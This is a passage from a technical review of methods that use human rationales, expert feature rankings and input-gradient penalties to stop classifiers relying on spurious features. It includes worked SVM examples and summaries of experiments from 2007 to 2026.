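One of the paper's authors annotated 1,800 Internet Movie Database reviews, half of them favourable, marking an average of 8.55 rationales in each. With 1,600 training reviews, contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, cutting errors by about a third. Each figure is an average over nine overlapping training sets, all tested on the same 200 additional reviews.

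Most of the gain remained when only half the training reviews had rationales:

| Training reviews | No rationales | Rationales for half | Rationales for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Zaidan and colleagues also timed four annotators on smaller sets of reviews. For three of them, labelling a review and marking rationales took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long as labelling alone. The fourth took 4.5 times as long. If rationales double the time, 800 reviews with rationales take about as long to annotate as 1,600 without them, and the classifier trained on the 800 was slightly more accurate (89.3% compared with 88.5%).

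Zaidan and colleagues also tested simpler uses of the rationales by training ordinary SVMs on three modified versions of the reviews. One version omitted the rationales, another kept only the rationales, and a third treated each rationale as a separate training example. All three SVMs did worse than one trained on the full reviews, and keeping only the rationales was worse than omitting them. The rest of the text evidently contained useful information, which the contrast method still lets the classifier use.

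That freedom is an advantage when the test reviews come from the same collection as the training reviews, as they did here, but less clearly so when some of the information is spurious. The experiment measured whether rationales let a classifier learn from less data. It did not include a feature whose connection with the label changed between training and testing, so the 92.2% is not evidence that contrast examples remove a shortcut.

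### A model of the annotator

In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) noted that their earlier method was specific to SVMs and required a sensible way to delete evidence. A missing word is unremarkable because most words are missing from most documents, but pixels have no natural default value. If an annotator highlights the crossing in a handwritten 8 to distinguish it from a 0, turning those pixels white would create new shapes that the classifier might respond to.

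Their alternative treats the highlighting itself as data to predict. It has one set of parameters, θ, for the classifier and another, φ, for the annotator's habits. Leaving aside a term that discourages extreme parameters, training maximises the product over all examples of

p(y | x, θ) · p(r | x, y, θ, φ),

where r records which words the annotator highlighted. The first factor is an ordinary probabilistic classifier. The second depends on θ because an annotator is more likely to highlight words that strongly support the label. In one fitted model, the word "succeeds" had a classifier weight of 0.13, which made the odds of highlighting it in a favourable review about seven times those of a word with weight zero. The parameters φ also describe habits such as marking long phrases or stopping at punctuation, so the model can attribute some highlighted words to style.

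This changes how unmarked words affect training. If a word has a large weight but annotators rarely highlight it, the second factor becomes smaller, which favors reducing the weight during training. The contrast constraint doesn't directly favor reducing the weights of unmarked words. However, Zaidan and Eisner didn't test the model on a spurious feature, and annotators may also skip relevant words.

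The second factor can easily dominate, because 100 reviews have only 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each marked or unmarked. Zaidan and Eisner therefore multiplied this factor's logarithm by a number typically between 1/300 and 1/50. Without this adjustment, the model predicted the highlighting better but classified reviews noticeably worse.

The comparison used 100 reviews annotated by each of four people. Contrast examples improved the SVM's accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the annotator. The generative model improved the accuracy of a comparable probabilistic classifier by 3 to 6 points. With larger training sets, it was also more accurate than the contrast method, although the difference was not statistically significant at three of the sizes, including the largest.

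### Removing evidence from images

Donahue and Grauman (2011), in *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, deleted evidence from images without editing pixels. Their classifier represented an image as a collection of local visual features, each with a position. Annotators outlined the region that had most influenced their label, and the algorithm dropped the features inside it. In a second version, annotators named influential attributes such as "smiling", and the algorithm lowered the estimated strength of those attributes.

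They tested the outlines on 15 types of scene, training a separate classifier for each. Contrast examples gave the best average precision for 13 of the 15, but the gains were often tiny. For kitchens, precision rose from 0.120 with ordinary training to 0.140, but for tall buildings it rose only from 0.0688 to 0.0689. As in the film review experiment, training on the outlined regions alone was usually worse than using contrast examples.

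Donahue and Grauman also trained classifiers to predict whether website users had rated a person as attractive. For pictures of men, a classifier trained on 25 images per class with the researchers' own rationales reached 55.4% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for one trained on 100 images per class without rationales. Guessing would give 50%, so both classifiers had learned little. The test data also resembled the training data, so these results don't show how the method handles a shortcut.

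### Ranking losses on masked inputs

The pseudoexample trick works because a linear score has the property w·x − w·v = w·(x − v), which turns a comparison of two examples into a constraint on one point. A neural network with score f generally lacks this property, and x − v might not be a meaningful input. Kernel SVMs, however, are linear in a transformed set of features, and Donahue and Grauman point out that the contrast method extends to them directly.

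The comparison between x and v is still possible for any model that produces a score. One can add the ranking loss

max(0, μ − y[f(x) − f(v)])

to the ordinary training loss. It is zero once the original's score exceeds the contrast example's by μ in the direction of the label. The method remains model-specific because it changes the training objective.

The ranking loss also has the main limitation of the contrast constraint. If the score is the sum of a relevant part and a spurious part, the spurious part is the same for x and v and cancels in f(x) − f(v), so the loss can be zero no matter how large the spurious part is.

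Several papers from 2026 use losses of this kind in models that answer questions about images. These models often ignore the picture and rely on the wording of the question or on what is usually true. In *When Evidence Vanishes*, Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small medical models to imitate larger ones. They masked the relevant part of the image and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer fell. The loss penalized the small model if its lead fell by less than a set fraction of the large model's drop, so the large model's drop determined μ for each example.

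A network could satisfy such a loss by lowering its score whenever it detects a mask. Lan and colleagues checked for this by also masking random regions of the same size. On questions about retinal images, after ordinary imitation training, masking the relevant region reduced the correct answer's lead by 0.786 more than random masking did. After training with the penalty, this difference was 2.023. Accuracy on unmasked images differed by only 0.11 percentage points between the two training methods. With the penalty, the small model depended more on the relevant region, but the test did not show whether it had stopped using shortcuts elsewhere.

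The choice of what to mask matters. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a ranking loss with a fixed margin to reduce hallucinations, statements about an image that the image doesn't support. It made 30 randomly masked copies of each image and kept the one least similar to the original, as measured by a separate image model. On a benchmark of 96 questions, the trained model scored 3.02 out of 6, compared with 2.81 without the ranking loss. Replacing these masks with random blocks, crops or rotations gave scores between 2.47 and 2.69, so poorly chosen contrast examples were worse than none. On a second benchmark, crops did better than no ranking loss, while random blocks did worse.

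No person marks the evidence in this procedure, so if the most prominent part of an image is a shortcut, the mask may cover it and the loss will then train the model to rely on it. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) carries a similar risk because its method magnifies the regions the model already attends to. Its loss compares the probability of the same correct answer under three versions of an image, and trains the model to make that probability highest with the magnified evidence and lowest with a degraded image. With Qwen2.5-VL, average hallucination rates fell from 24.3% to 22.3%, compared with 23.7% after ordinary preference training. The method includes other new losses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

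*Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (Muhamath, 2026) tested the assumption that removing evidence should reduce confidence. Fully masking the object a question was about reduced a model's accuracy by 28.2 percentage points, while masking an equally large region elsewhere reduced it by 0.6. Muhamath then trained a small add-on to estimate whether the model's answer was correct, using a ranking loss over five levels of masking. The share of neighbouring levels in the wrong order fell from 33.0% to 30.3%, but the add-on did not become clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Muhamath also notes that a partial mask sometimes removes a distraction, so confidence can reasonably rise. Contrast constraints need slack for such cases and for annotators' mistakes.

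### Other uses of rationales in training

The difference f(x) − f(v), called comprehensiveness, has also become a standard measure of explanations. It measures how much a model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a related quantity to train a model to highlight its own evidence, and test the result on the film reviews from 2007. They deliberately do not train the classifier on the altered inputs, so the procedure identifies the evidence the classifier uses but does not correct the classifier.

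Another option is to compare rationales with other parts of the same text. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a loss that rewards a classifier for scoring the correct class higher when given the human rationale than when given randomly chosen words. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) describes a stricter design, in which one network learns from human rationales to select words and a second network receives only those words. This excludes a spurious word completely if the first network leaves it out.

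Many recent text classifiers use rationales to train attention, the weights with which a neural network combines information from different words. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, adds a loss for differences between the attention weights and the words annotators highlighted. But changing the attention weights may not change what drives the prediction. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), such training raised the agreement between attention and human rationales from 35.6 to 78.6 on a 100-point scale, but agreement stayed at about 51 for an explainer based on input gradients.

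*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested attention training with four language models on 14 tasks. It improved average performance on only six to eight tasks per model. The result most relevant to shortcuts came from argument recognition, where models tend to learn topic vocabulary instead of the structure of an argument. Rationales improved the performance of BERT, an older model, by 14% when the test topics differed from the training topics, compared with 1% when they were the same. The other three models did not benefit on new topics.

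Annotators also disagree about what counts as evidence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.49 and 0.62 on the rationales in two hate speech datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kamp and colleagues found that using every word highlighted by any annotator mostly worked better than using only the words that all annotators highlighted. The broader choice has a drawback for correcting a shortcut, because the rationale will include the spurious feature if even one annotator highlights it.

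## Feature rankings as constraints on a support vector machine

Small and colleagues designed the constrained weight space SVM to learn from an expert's ranking of features. It turns each comparison, such as "terrific" above "lively", into a constraint on the weights of a linear SVM. Training then determines how far apart the weights are.

### From a ranking to a constraint

If an expert ranks feature j above feature k, the SVM must satisfy

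wⱼ − wₖ ≥ ρⱼₖ,

where ρⱼₖ is a gap that training chooses along with the weights. The objective rewards large gaps:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C₁ Σ ξᵢ − C₂ Σ ρⱼₖ,

subject to this constraint for every ranked pair and the usual constraints for the training points. C₁ is the price of slack, written C in earlier sections, and C₂ is the reward for each unit of gap. Every ranked weight must also stay between a lower bound τ₋ and an upper bound τ₊. Features that the expert leaves out have no such constraints.

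In the simplest form of the method, called polarity, the expert only sorts words into favourable and unfavourable. Each pair of one favourable and one unfavourable word adds a constraint to the SVM, so 70 favourable and 11 unfavourable words produce 770 constraints.

In the ranked form, the expert sorts the words into ordered classes, and the constraints link only neighbouring classes. The words "terrific", "lively", "muddy" and "terrible" give three comparisons, including one between "lively", the weakest favourable word, and "muddy", the weakest unfavourable one.

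The expert can also specify the relative sizes of the gaps. The constraint becomes wⱼ − wₖ ≥ ρ·g, where g depends on the two ranks. One ρ scales the gaps between favourable words and another scales those between unfavourable words. A linear function makes the gaps between adjacent classes equal, while an exponential function makes them larger near the strongest words. For example, if the weights follow e^(−r), where r is 1 for the strongest class, the gap between the first and second classes is about 2.7 times the gap between the second and third. This suits an expert who thinks that "horrible" is far stronger evidence against a film than "long".

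### Choosing the reward

In the shared example, the ordinary SVM has the weights (0.2, 0.4). Suppose an expert ranks the first feature above the second. With one comparison, the three forms amount to the same constraint. The reward makes ρ as large as the constraint allows, so ρ = w₁ − w₂. Without slack or bounds, the SVM therefore minimises

½(w₁² + w₂²) − C₂(w₁ − w₂), subject to w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1.

The solution is

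w₁ = (1 + 6C₂)/5 and w₂ = (2 − 3C₂)/5.

The table shows the effect of different rewards on two points that should both have positive scores.

| C₂ | Weights | w₁ − w₂ | Score of (1, −2) | Score of (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.2 | −0.6 | 4.2 |
| 1/9 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0 | −0.33 | 3.67 |
| 1/3 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 2/3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1.4, −0.2) | 1.6 | 1.8 | −0.6 |

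If C₂ is below 1/9, the weights violate the ranking, because the formulas allow ρ to be negative. The ranking is therefore a preference that the training data can outweigh.

An SVM can also obey the ranking and still make mistakes. If C₂ is between 1/9 and 1/4, w₁ is larger than w₂, but the SVM still misclassifies (1, −2), because classifying it correctly requires w₁ to be more than twice w₂. The spurious feature's values are twice as large, and comparing weights ignores that. Small and colleagues avoided this problem because their features only recorded whether a word was present, so all had the same scale.

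A reward of 2/3 removes the spurious weight, and a larger reward makes it negative. With C₂ = 1, the SVM misclassifies the point (1, 10), although both features have the sign that accompanied the label +1 in training. Three copies of a counterexample caused the same overcorrection. Small and colleagues chose C₂ by cross-validation, which has the same weakness here as with contrast examples.

The bounds limit how far the reward can push the weights. Small and colleagues first trained an ordinary SVM, then set τ₊ to twice its largest weight and τ₋ to twice its smallest. A text classifier normally has negative weights for some words, so this range includes zero. But in the shared example, both original weights are positive and the range is 0.4 to 0.8. The spurious weight can't fall below its original value of 0.4, so the score of (1, −2) can't exceed 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0, which would prevent the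 correction from working.

A lower bound of zero works better here, since C₂ = 1 then gives (1, 0). But the same bound on every ranked word would stop unfavourable words from having negative weights, so correcting a shortcut requires separate bounds for each feature.

### Encoding irrelevance

An expert who considers a feature irrelevant can set both of its bounds to zero, which in a linear model is equivalent to deleting it. A less certain expert could choose a narrow range around zero.

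*Rotational Prior Knowledge for SVMs* (Epshteyn and DeJong, 2005) instead proposes constraining the direction of the weight vector. The simplest constraints fix the signs of some weights. For example, the word "atheism" must count towards the atheism newsgroup and "gun" against it. Sign constraints wouldn't help in the shared example, where both weights are already positive.

The stronger constraint limits the angle between the weight vector and a direction supplied in advance. If that direction is (1, 0), the SVM classifies (1, −2) correctly whenever the limit is below about 26.6 degrees. Tightening the limit further moves the spurious weight towards zero but never makes it negative, whereas increasing C₂ can.

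Alexander and Mortveit (2026), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, separate the question of whether a feature belongs in a linear regression from the size of its coefficient. Each feature has a switch z, equal to 0 or 1, and a switch at 0 forces the coefficient to zero. If experts give the feature a probability e of belonging in the model, the objective, which training minimises, gains the term

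−z log(e/(1 − e)).

A probability of 0.5 has no effect, 0.1 adds a penalty of about 2.2 for including the feature, and 0 excludes it. The penalty is fixed, but the improvement in fit from a shortcut grows with the number of training examples, so with enough data it can outweigh the penalty for any probability above zero.

Alexander and Mortveit also convert rankings into probabilities. A feature that every expert ranks first gets a probability of 1, and one that every expert ranks last gets 0. In the shared example, ranking the first feature above the second would exclude the second and give the weights (1, 0). The same rule would exclude the last word in a list of twenty relevant words, so the experts would need to know that a feature they all rank last is excluded. The paper derives the method but contains no experiments.

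A language model can take the expert's place. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) describes an earlier method, LLM-Lasso, which asks a language model how important each feature is. It uses the answers to adjust the penalties on a linear model's weights, and sets how much to rely on them by cross-validation. The paper warns that the variance of cross-validation can lead to too much reliance on the language model. If the held-out data contain a shortcut, cross-validation can also lead to too little reliance on the language model when its answers are correct.

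### Screening medical abstracts

Small and colleagues developed their method for systematic reviews, which gather the research on a clinical question. Reviewers typically screen 2,000 to 5,000 abstracts, and only a minority are relevant. A word such as "humans" is weak evidence that an abstract is relevant. An expert can state this directly, whereas a classifier would need many of the rare relevant abstracts to learn it.

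They tested the method on abstracts from two reviews. The ranked terms came from outside the experiment, and a clinician involved in the Proton Beam review supplied the terms for that review.

| | Proton Beam | COPD |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 4,748 | 1,606 |
| Relevant abstracts | 243 | 196 |
| Terms indicating relevance | 70, in 6 classes | 15, in 3 classes |
| Terms indicating irrelevance | 11, in 3 classes | 7, in 2 classes |

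Small and colleagues varied the number of relevant abstracts from 50 to 243 for Proton Beam and from 40 to 196 for COPD, and randomly discarded irrelevant abstracts to make the two classes equal in size for training. They measured performance with F₂, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, because missing a relevant study is worse than reading an irrelevant one. A classifier with 90% recall and 30% precision has an F₂ of 0.64, while one with 30% recall and 90% precision has an F₂ of 0.35.

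On both collections, every version of the constrained SVM (polarity, ranked, linear and exponential) outperformed an ordinary SVM and three other methods. The advantage was largest when there were the fewest labelled abstracts. Small and colleagues report the results as curves, without summary numbers.

Epshteyn and DeJong found the same pattern when they predicted the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. Fixing the signs of seven weights reduced the error, especially with few training examples. They also analysed generalisation from limited data theoretically, and showed that narrowing the permitted range of directions continues to reduce the fat-shattering dimension, a measure of the classifier's flexibility that takes the margin into account.

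These experiments show that expert knowledge can substitute for labels. As in the film review experiment, the training and test examples came from the same collection, so the results are not evidence that the method removes a shortcut.

### Labelled features without a ranking

Two of the methods in the comparison use words that an annotator has assigned to a class but not ranked. *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) applies generalized expectation criteria to such words to constrain a model's predictions on unlabelled documents. If an annotator assigns "puck" to hockey, the model's average prediction for documents containing "puck" should be close to a target such as 90% hockey. Pooling multinomials, as described in *Active Dual Supervision* (Melville and Sindhwani, 2009), combines two estimates of how often each word occurs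 in each class, one from labelled documents and the other from the labelled words.

The three annotators in Druck and colleagues' study labelled words 3.7 times as fast as documents on average. But neither method removes a spurious feature that is missing from the list. Pooling multinomials still counts the evidence for it from the labelled documents. Generalized expectation can even give it weight, because a penalty on large weights favours spreading weight across words that occur together, such as "puck" and "goal". In the shared example, assigning the first feature to class +1 only requires the model to give (1, 2) a high probability of being in that class. The smallest weights that achieve this again point in the direction (1, 2), so the model still misclassifies (1, −2).

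Rankings also depend on someone including the spurious feature. An expert who hasn't seen the classifier's explanations is unlikely to think of giving "Posting" a low rank. Melville and Sindhwani compared ways of choosing which words to show an annotator. Choosing the words whose class the model was least certain about wasted questions on neutral words, while choosing those it was most certain about worked significantly better. The second strategy should also show the annotator a strong shortcut early. However, their simulated annotator could only answer "positive", "negative" or "don't know", and none of these answers marks a word as one the model should ignore.

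### One importance for each feature

A linear SVM has one weight per feature, so a ranking gives each feature the same importance in every example. This is a reasonable approximation for "terrific" in film reviews, although it fails for "not terrific" if the features are single words. It doesn't work for the pixels of ordinary photographs, because the same pixel can show a bird in one picture and water in another.

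The expert also has to understand the features. Nobody can say whether the 40th coordinate of a learned embedding, a neural network's numerical representation of an input, should count for more than the 41st. Sometimes a different representation solves the problem. In the toy colour dataset, a single pixel is uninformative about the class, but Teso and Kersting's features record whether two pixels match, and an expert could rank the corner pairs above the others. Kernel SVMs make this harder because they usually work with transformed features whose weights are never listed explicitly.

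Ranking individual features doesn't control their combined effect, either. The earlier variant of the shared example has three spurious features and a positive point at (1, 2, 2, 2). If the first weight must be at least as large as each of the others, with no reward for a larger gap, the SVM sets all four weights to 1/7. The relevant feature ties for the largest weight, but a positive point whose three spurious features have changed sign scores −5/7.

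### Orderings in additive and neural models

Later methods apply orderings to models that aren't linear. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so its output is a constant plus f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on. Instead of comparing weights, one can compare the slopes of the curves. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) applies this to credit scoring, where a longer delay in payment should lower a customer's score more than a shorter one. The training penalty, as given in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023), is the sum of

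max(0, fₖ′(x) − fⱼ′(x))²

over sampled values of x, where feature j should matter more than feature k. It is zero wherever the slopes have the right order.

This penalty compares the slopes at the same value of both features. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) also considers a stronger condition, under which feature j must have the steeper slope whatever values the two features take. An additive model often can't satisfy this condition usefully. If the curve for the more important feature levels off anywhere, the curve for the less important one must be flat everywhere, since neither may slope downwards.

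Chen and Ye give an example with two kinds of late payment. The risk of default is 0.3 after one payment more than 60 days late, 0.4 after two, and 0.2 after one that is 30 to 59 days late. An additive model gives a customer with one of each a risk of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 for two of the more serious kind. The error may not show up in the training data if they contain no such customer. Chen and Ye solve this by letting the two features share a joint function.

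These constraints suit features that are all relevant but differ in importance. In the shared example, they would require 0 ≤ w₂ ≤ w₁. The shortest weight vector is then (1/3, 1/3), which still misclassifies (1, −2).

*Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, 2026) extends rankings to any differentiable model. It measures a feature's contribution with integrated gradients, which average the input gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one and multiply that average by the change in the feature. The average difference between two features' shares of the total must lie between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit guards against excessive gaps, much as Small and colleagues' bounds do.

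Contributions account for scale. For a linear model and a reference input of zero, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. Ranking the first feature above the second at the point (1, 2) therefore requires w₁ > 2w₂, which is the same condition as classifying (1, −2) correctly. However, Fouladi and Rahmani average signed contributions. The signs are reversed at (−1, −2), so in the shared example the average difference between the two features' contributions is zero whatever the weights are. Comparing absolute contributions would avoid this cancellation.

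Fouladi and Rahmani's experiment used synthetic data with ten features and took the ranking from a larger "teacher" network instead of an expert. A linear model trained with the ranking had a mean squared error of 292 on validation data, compared with 1,004 for the same model trained without it. Fouladi and Rahmani attribute the improvement to the ranking, but the penalty for violating the ranking was 0.0005 with the constraints and 0.0004 without them, so the constrained model did not follow the ranking more closely. An ordinary linear model fitted to 1,000 examples with ten features should come close to the lowest error that any linear model can achieve on similar data. The unconstrained model's much higher error suggests that it had not finished training, which makes the comparison weak evidence that the ranking helps.

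## Penalties on input gradients

A neural network's input gradient measures how sensitive a prediction is to each feature, even though the network has no single weight for each one. Ross and colleagues use this gradient in their method, "right for the right reasons". A person marks irrelevant features in an annotation mask, and training penalises large gradients for those features.

### The three parts of the loss

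Suppose the model has parameters θ and gives example n a probability pₙₖ of belonging to class k. Training minimises

Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + β Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first part is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the cross-entropy is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

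The second part is the new penalty. The mask entry Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j of example n is irrelevant. The penalty adds up the log probabilities of all classes, takes the derivative of that sum with respect to each masked feature, and squares it. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's strength.

The third part, weight decay, matters more than its routine appearance suggests. It keeps the parameters small, which makes the model's output change more smoothly with its input.

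If the mask is all zeros, the penalty vanishes and the loss contains only the cross-entropy and weight decay. A mask of all ones discourages sensitivity to every feature. This is an older technique, which *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) traces to Drucker and LeCun (1991).

One could also reward large gradients on the relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a good model's gradients are often small far from the decision boundary, even for relevant features, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be, whereas gradients on irrelevant features should be zero.

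They also preferred penalising the masked features to deleting them, because annotators make mistakes and the model can still use a penalised feature if the data strongly support it. Unlike counterexamples, the penalty doesn't require a rule for altering the feature.

### Which gradient to penalise

Gradients that are flat far from the decision boundary would be a problem for the penalty, because a confident model could rely on a spurious feature and pay almost nothing. The choice of log probabilities largely avoids this. Take a logistic model with two classes, where p = σ(w·x + b) is the probability of the first class. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)w and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −pw, so their sum is

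(1 − 2p)w.

The table compares this with two other gradients that one could penalise.

| p | Gradient of p | Gradient of log p | Gradient of log p + log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25w | 0.5w | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09w | 0.1w | −0.8w |
| 0.99 | 0.01w | 0.01w | −0.98w |

The first two gradients shrink as the model becomes confident, while the sum approaches the full weight vector. Ross and colleagues chose the sum because, in their tests, penalising log probabilities worked best and summing over classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

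The sum has a weakness too, because its gradient is zero when a two-class model gives both classes the same probability. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less confident, although the cross-entropy discourages this. If the weights start close to zero, so does the penalty, which can then only act once the model has begun to use the spurious feature. With more classes, the gradient is still zero when all of them have the same probability, but it need not be zero when a digit classifier splits most of its probability between 3 and 7.

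### The shared example

The gradient of a linear score is w, so in the shared example a penalty on the score's sensitivity to the second feature is a penalty on w₂². Using the score instead of log probabilities drops the factor (1 − 2p) and allows an exact solution. The SVM minimises

½(w₁² + w₂²) + (λ/2)w₂², subject to w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1.

The constraint holds with equality at the solution, so w₁ = 1 − 2w₂. Substituting this and setting the derivative to zero gives (5 + λ)w₂ = 2, and hence

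w₁ = (1 + λ)/(5 + λ) and w₂ = 2/(5 + λ).

The score of the test point (1, −2) is (λ − 3)/(5 + λ), so the SVM classifies it correctly once λ exceeds 3.

| λ | Weights | Score of (1, −2) | Score of (1, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | −3.8 |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | −0.33 | −3 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0 | −2 |
| 15 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 95 | (0.96, 0.02) | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The spurious weight shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and a point with an extreme spurious value, such as (1, −10), needs a λ above 19. The weight never becomes negative, however large λ is, whereas extra counterexamples and large ranking rewards both pushed it past zero. A squared gradient is smallest at zero, so this penalty favours a model that ignores the spurious feature.

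The λ required depends on the units of the feature. If the training points were (1, a) and (−1, −a), the SVM would classify (1, −a) correctly once λ exceeded a² − 1. This threshold is 3 for a = 2 and 399 for a = 20. A feature with large values can dominate the score even when its weight is small, and a small weight adds little to the penalty.

The 2017 loss behaves somewhat differently on the same two points. Without weight decay, a logistic model can always lower its cross-entropy by increasing w₁. The total loss approaches zero only as w₁ grows without bound and w₂ shrinks to zero, so any positive λ would drive w₂ to zero if training continued indefinitely. With weight decay or early stopping, a small λ may not be enough to do this.

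### The 2017 experiments

Ross and colleagues used a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and λ = 1,000 in most experiments.

On Decoy MNIST, masking the grey patch in every training image raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on ordinary MNIST. The mask's position had to vary between images because the patch appeared in different corners.

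On the combined iris and tumour data, the network had lost 11 percentage points of accuracy without the four iris features. After training with those features masked, its accuracy was almost identical with and without them. The dataset has only 100 examples, but this result is an average over 350 random train-test splits.

On the toy colour data, masking the corners made the network learn the top-row rule instead of the corner rule, but this took roughly 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty (0.2%) were consistently enough when every training batch included annotated images. Otherwise, with batches of 256 drawn from about 20,000 images, a batch would contain fewer than one of the 50 on average, and many updates would involve no penalty. Over a wide intermediate range of penalty strengths and annotation counts, the network used a mixture of both rules.

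Masks also changed how much data the network needed. It reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples when the mask covered every pixel except the corners, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But masking only the corners reduced accuracy when training data were scarce, probably because the remaining rule is harder to learn, so removing a shortcut can increase the number of labels required.

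These conditions were favourable because the researchers had built the first two shortcuts themselves and knew exactly which features to mask, and because the networks were tiny by current standards.

### Choosing the penalty strength

Cross-validation is as unreliable for choosing λ as it is for choosing the settings of contrast examples and feature rankings. If the held-out data contain the spurious feature, cross-validation tends to select a λ near zero.

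Ross and colleagues propose increasing λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy have roughly equal magnitudes, a rule that doesn't use validation accuracy. In their tests, accuracy without the shortcut was highest where the initial values of the two terms were similar, and a tenfold error in λ made little difference. If λ is far too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing.

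The rule also adjusts λ for a feature's units. If the feature's values are ten times as large and its gradient is a tenth as large, the squared gradient is a hundredth as large, so balancing the terms requires a λ a hundred times as large. The threshold a² − 1 in the shared example grows in this way. But the rule is a heuristic, and balanced terms don't guarantee that the model has stopped using the feature.

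### Training without a mask

Sometimes nobody knows which feature is spurious. For this case, Ross and colleagues propose "find-another-explanation", which trains a series of models that must differ from one another:

1. Train a model without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on all the training examples. For each example, mask every feature whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one.
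3. Train a new model with this mask.
4. Add the new model's most important features to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

With c = 0.67, a typical step masks 2% to 5% of the features. A person then examines the models and chooses the one whose predictions have the best reasons behind them.

On the toy colour data, the second model learned the rule that the first had ignored. The third, barred from both rules, did no better than chance. On the iris and tumour data, the first model relied heavily on the iris features, while later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary MNIST. Results on the newsgroup posts were less clear, since the important words changed between models and test accuracy was unstable.

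More rounds aren't necessarily better. In some Decoy MNIST runs, the last models began to use the patch again. The shared example suggests a reason. The first SVM has weights (0.2, 0.4), so the procedure masks the second feature, and with a large λ the next SVM has weights close to (1, 0). The procedure then masks the first feature too. The penalty now applies equally to both weights, so the third SVM has weights (0.2, 0.4) again.

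*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) applies a related idea to text within a single training run. It fine-tunes RoBERTa, a transformer language model, to judge whether a text is favourable. For each text, the method scores every token (a word or part of a word) by multiplying the gradient by the model's internal values, then penalises the scores of the top quarter. No person labels the spurious tokens, so the penalty can fall on a word like "terrible" as easily as on a hashtag.

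In the hardest of their four transfers, Harkare and colleagues trained on reviews and tested on tweets. The gap between the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on the two kinds of text was 0.244 with their method, between 0.238 and 0.264 with four established methods, and 0.261 when their method chose tokens at random. The difference between their method and the best established one could be due to chance. Selecting tokens by gradient seems better than selecting them at random, but this is weak evidence that the selected tokens were the spurious ones.

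### The cost of second derivatives

An ordinary training step uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters θ. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training must differentiate that derivative with respect to θ. The standard technique is double backpropagation, in which one pass computes the input gradient and another differentiates the result, including the operations of the first pass. The software has to keep the intermediate values of both passes in memory.

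Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, judged that double backpropagation did not scale to large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. If ℓ(x) is the loss on an input and d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of its gradient, then for a small step h

‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)².

The right-hand side contains only ordinary losses, so one backward pass can differentiate it with respect to the parameters. Finlay and Oberman used this to train networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, in only 50% more time than ordinary training. They penalised the whole gradient to protect models against tiny malicious changes to an image. A mask would fit into the same formula if d were the direction of the masked gradient. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports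 a similar saving for gradients with respect to the parameters, where training with the finite difference takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training.

Exact second derivatives are especially resource-intensive for transformers. Attention layers compare every token with every other, producing a table whose size grows with the square of the text's length. For 8,192 tokens, a batch of four texts and 12 parallel attention heads, one such table has about 3.2 billion entries. FlashAttention, the usual remedy, avoids storing the whole table by computing it in small blocks, but it doesn't support the second backward pass.

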